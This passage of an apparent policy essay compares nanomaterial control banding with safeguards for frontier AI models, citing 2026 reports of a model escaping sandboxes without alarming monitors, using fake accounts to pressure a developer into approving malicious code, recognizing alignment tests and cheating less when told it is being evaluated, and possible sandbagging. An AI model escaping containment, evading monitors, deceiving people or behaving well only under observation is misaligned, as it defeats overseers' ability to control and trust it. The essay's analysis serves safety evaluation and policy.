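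*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AISI experiment in which skill at escaping undetected did rise. A monitoring program had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Its undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

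A drop in how often models try to escape can offset a rise in how often they succeed. Suppose a new model tries to escape in 4% of cases instead of 40%, but succeeds in 45% of its attempts instead of 15%. Escapes fall from 6% of cases to 1.8%, even though the sandbox stops a smaller share of attempts. But this protection depends on the model's training, whereas a glove box works without any change to the powder.

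The best reply is to rely more on safeguards whose strength depends on something other than the model's ability.

| Safeguard | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|
| No network connection | Small, if the connection is really absent |
| Limits on who can use the model | Small for misuse by users, but the limits do not restrain the model itself |
| Giving users only finished results | Small for misuse by users, with the same limitation |
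| Security for the weights | Moderate, because a capable model could help a thief |
| Classifiers that block requests | Moderate, because the help an attacker gets by evading them is worth more |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Large, because the model may learn to avoid raising an alarm |

Giving users only a model's finished results resembles buying a nanomaterial as a liquid suspension instead of a powder. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can directly access and steer a model. The risk is much lower if they receive only a software patch or a security alert.

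Restricting access to approved users would not exclude the people who were using the models during the incidents of 2026. They were developers and government testers, who would be the first to be approved. Classifiers are also imperfect. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, reports that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for the previous generation. They could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

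AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident with Mythos 5. Before resuming them, it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Of these changes, the limits on internet access should hold up best as models improve.

### Compute and benchmarks are uncertain predictors

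The nanomaterial tools use particle size, shape and solubility because toxicologists have linked all three to harm. The links are imprecise, as shown by the thick carbon nanotube that scored too low, but they have a physical explanation. Nothing comparable explains why 10²⁵ training operations should make a model dangerous in biology rather than another field.

More computation generally produces a more capable model, and dangerous skills can come with general ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks and that the model's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A developer filling in a form could have truthfully answered "no" when asked whether it had trained the model to hack, and the model would have seemed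 safer than it was. Questions about compute or coding scores would have been more useful, though they could not have identified the danger.

Prediction would be easier if models improved gradually, because developers could extrapolate from the previous one. But Anthropic saw a "striking leap" in many benchmark scores between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale."

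Benchmarks of a specific dangerous skill are closer to a toxicity test than general benchmarks are, but their scores are still hard to translate into risk. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Mythos 5.2, the newer model, found about 10% more vulnerabilities, or missed about 44% fewer. Neither figure measures how much more damage an attacker could do with the newer model, because an attack takes more than finding a flaw.

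Exercises with human participants test more directly how much a model helps people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from one that included a task about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in that task, 13 thought they could not have completed it in 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model saved time without making the plans workable. The participants' opinions are also weak evidence, since they did not try the task both with and without the model.

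Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach Anthropic's higher biology threshold, but argues that the company should make clear what result would have reached it. The CB Nanotool's thresholds are clearer. Its weights may be guesses, but anyone can see that a severity score of 76 leads to stricter precautions than a score of 75.

Evaluators use other evidence besides benchmarks. For its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) combined Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks with a questionnaire, an interview with a member of the company's staff and a few tests of its own. It later assessed Mythos 5.2 and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate this research (METR, 2026). This approach resembles NIOSH's Tier 3, where an expert weighs the evidence because the standard data do not settle the question.

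Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a rough measure is good enough to decide which models to test. Suppose developers release 50 models, of which 5 are dangerous, and a compute threshold picks out 4 of the dangerous models and 10 harmless ones. The threshold would be wrong about 10 of those 14 models if it were used as a hazard rating, but testing only those 14 would cut the testing by almost three quarters and miss one dangerous model. Regulators would need another way to find that model, such as the European Commission's power to designate a smaller model.

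### Models can recognize tests

Unlike a powder, whose toxicity stays the same during testing, an AI model may behave differently if it detects a test. Good test results would then be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

AISI has been tracking how easily human or automated monitors could catch a model misbehaving, and in December 2026 it published results from its pre-release tests of models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

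The 96% figure comes from tests, so it does not show that the model can tell a test from real work. If the model also suspected it was being tested in 96% of ordinary tasks, the suspicion would be useless for deciding when to behave well. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility.

Anthropic's audit looked for an effect of test awareness on the model's choices. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour.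 The awareness could make the model more careful, less careful or merely different.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A tester who included that line would have underestimated the newer model's cheating about fivefold. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls the research very tentative.

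Test awareness also makes it harder to explain the improvement in Anthropic's sandbox tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed after the incident that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The improvement should last after release if it came from training, but may not if it came from awareness.

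A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave seriously in use. Well-behaved models always pass the test, and dangerous ones pass only 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 2.4%:

0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024

If dangerous models recognize the test and pass it 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 17%, so the developer learns very little from the test it paid for.

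Defenders of precautionary rules can reply that if a good result is weak evidence, the developer has more reason to keep treating the model's behaviour as unknown. A bad result can still be strong evidence. AISI's exercise revealed a serious problem in a model whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low" at its release in June. NIOSH's banding process similarly gives limited evidence of harm more weight than limited evidence of safety.

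The objection weakens the claim that strict defaults encourage testing, because that claim assumed a test could clear the model. Better tests could restore the incentive, especially if they closely resemble ordinary work or examine the model's internal states as well as its answers. Reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough, because models can solve some hard problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with problems that AISI estimated would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way.

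A model's awareness of being tested is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that solves a difficult problem has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the test. Awareness becomes a problem again if the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of sandbagging, although its *Risk Report* acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

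### Abilities change after release

A nanomaterial usually keeps its properties unless someone grinds, heats or dissolves it. But an AI model can become more useful, and more dangerous, when its users connect it to a search engine or to scaffolding, which is software that divides a long job into steps. The trade association techUK notes in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that scaffolding is still a key factor in extending what AI systems can do. Agents that can use search tools or run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. Further training can also add skills or make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

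Banding tools already deal with a simple form of this problem. ANSES moves a solid up three emission bands if the work will turn it into dust. A developer could similarly test a model with the best tools that users are likely to have, and repeat the assessment when better ones appear. If the new result is worse, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it the same day.

This reply fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. Anthropic's current models show how much protection would be lost. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable's stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Anyone who had the weights could run the model without those safeguards.

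Suppose there is a 5% chance that users will discover a dangerous ability after release that would cause $1 million of harm a month. If the developer can restrict the model after one month, the expected harm is $50,000. If the developer has published the weights and people keep using them for five years, the expected harm is $3 million, 60 times as much.

A detection delay of one month may be optimistic. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company missed it in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. With a delay of seven months, publishing the weights would cause about nine times as much harm as running the model on the company's own computers. So two developers with equally capable models may need different precautions, and the one that plans to publish its weights needs stronger evidence beforehand.

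### The people harmed may be outsiders

Control banding protects workers who handle a material in normal operation, and ISO's version excludes accidents. But the organizations that AI agents attacked in 2026 had no part in the tests. XenoSpectrum reports that during AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. No measure of the testers' own exposure would have covered the developer.

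AI systems can also put many more people at risk. The highest category for the number of workers on the CB Nanotool's form is "over 15", while a popular AI system can have millions of users and may harm people who don't use it. Larger categories would be easy to add, but misuse is harder to fit into the form because some users will look for the system's weakest point.

A fume hood that removes 99% of a powder reduces a worker's exposure a hundredfold, but a classifier that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may protect much less against a determined person. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. The classifier may do worse than this because attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts are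 not independent. A safeguard against misuse therefore needs a rule about repeated attempts, which a fume hood doesn't need.

Supporters can reply that this is a limitation of the existing tools, not of banding in general. The Swiss Precautionary Matrix already covers consumers and the environment as well as workers. Biosafety levels are also meant to keep microbes from escaping and infecting the public. An AI version could rate exposure separately for normal use, accidents and deliberate misuse, then apply the strictest resulting control. Internal testing would also need a rating, because the 2026 incidents happened there.

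The law has not settled who must protect outsiders during such tests. Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents and could open them in December 2026 or January 2027. The companies could be fined up to 3% of their yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

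### Every new model may end up in the top band

Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform a task, but they cannot strictly show that an ability is absent, because they can never try every prompt and combination of tools. A rule requiring such proof would put every new model in the top band, much as ISO's and ANSES's methods gave the maximum control to all six nanomaterials NIOSH compared. The rating would then be useless for deciding which models need the most attention.

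In practice, developers avoid this by comparing a new model with their other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the model does not exceed the abilities of the company's stronger models.

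The comparison also passes on any error in the first rating. Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, and on 4 August AISI disclosed its incident with Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. Anthropic later raised its alignment risk rating to "low" for the next version. A nanomaterial tool would add a band for relying on a parent material, and Anthropic could make a similar allowance when it relies on a recent model whose behaviour it does not yet know well. The comparison is unavailable for the most capable new model, where caution matters most.

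A less demanding standard of proof would also keep some models out of the top band. METR's conclusion that full automation of AI research was "unlikely" is a judgement about probability, and a developer could decide in advance how low the probability must be. By the arithmetic used for the fume hood and the glove box, a safeguard that costs $5 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm is worth having if the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is above 0.5%. Below that, the developer can do without the safeguard even though the model may have the ability.

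Strict safeguards hinder useful work, though how much varies greatly between users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the safeguards to err on the side of blocking. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they sometimes caught harmless requests but triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, so the user usually got a weaker answer rather than none.

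Even with an average of 5%, the burden on a few people can be much larger. Pogorelec reports that Fable's classifiers still block most biology research tasks, so a biologist may see blocks all day while most other users see none. Organizations doing this work can apply for access to Mythos, which makes the burden smaller for a large institute than for a student working alone.

In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust. If it is right, more than half of the earlier blocks provided no protection. A strict default can therefore become less disruptive over time, as long as the developer keeps looking for unnecessary restrictions.

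AI developers could also use caution as an excuse to limit competition. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, says it is reasonable to have a restricted model and a public one with safeguards. But it objects that Anthropic also made Fable 5 less helpful to developers whose products might compete with the company's own. Separate bands for each hazard would make such an excuse easier to notice, because the AI developer would have to name the hazard that each restriction addresses.

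Rivals who ignore the rule pose a different problem. Suppose a developer's safeguards reduce the risk from each user by 90%, but some users leave for a rival with no safeguards. If the rival's system is as dangerous as the first developer's would be without safeguards, the total risk still falls unless every user leaves. If the rival's system is five times as dangerous, the safeguards increase the total risk once more than about 18% of users leave:

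0.1 × (1 − *s*) + 5*s* = 1, so *s* = 0.9 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 0.18

The objection that precautions cost AI companies users is strongest when many of those users would move to a much less careful company. It is weaker against securing model weights, which most users never notice. In workplaces, governments address this problem by requiring every employer to control hazardous substances, so that careful firms don't lose business to careless ones. For AI, a rule in only one country would only partly solve the problem, because users can switch to a foreign service more easily than a factory can move abroad.

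### Objections to the principle and to the details

Most of these difficulties concern the scores or the controls. If compute predicts danger poorly, a developer can test for the dangerous ability instead of scoring compute. If a sandbox becomes less effective as models improve, the developer can disconnect it from the internet or restrict what users receive. Reassessing models and rating accidents and misuse separately would address much of the concern about later changes and harm to outsiders. Developers can make all of these changes without treating unknown abilities as harmless.

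Models' awareness of tests is a more serious problem for the principle, because control banding treats ignorance as temporary. A hygienist puts an unknown powder in a glove box expecting that studies will eventually show whether it belongs there. If no test can convincingly show that a model is safe, the precaution may become permanent, and its burden will keep growing. That is a reason to compare the burden with the likely harm at regular intervals instead of waiting for proof.

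The argument from competition comes closest to a case against all precaution, because it implies that a careful developer can make the world less safe. It would justify dropping a particular safeguard if keeping it would drive many users to a very dangerous alternative, but it doesn't support a general rule of ignoring untested abilities.
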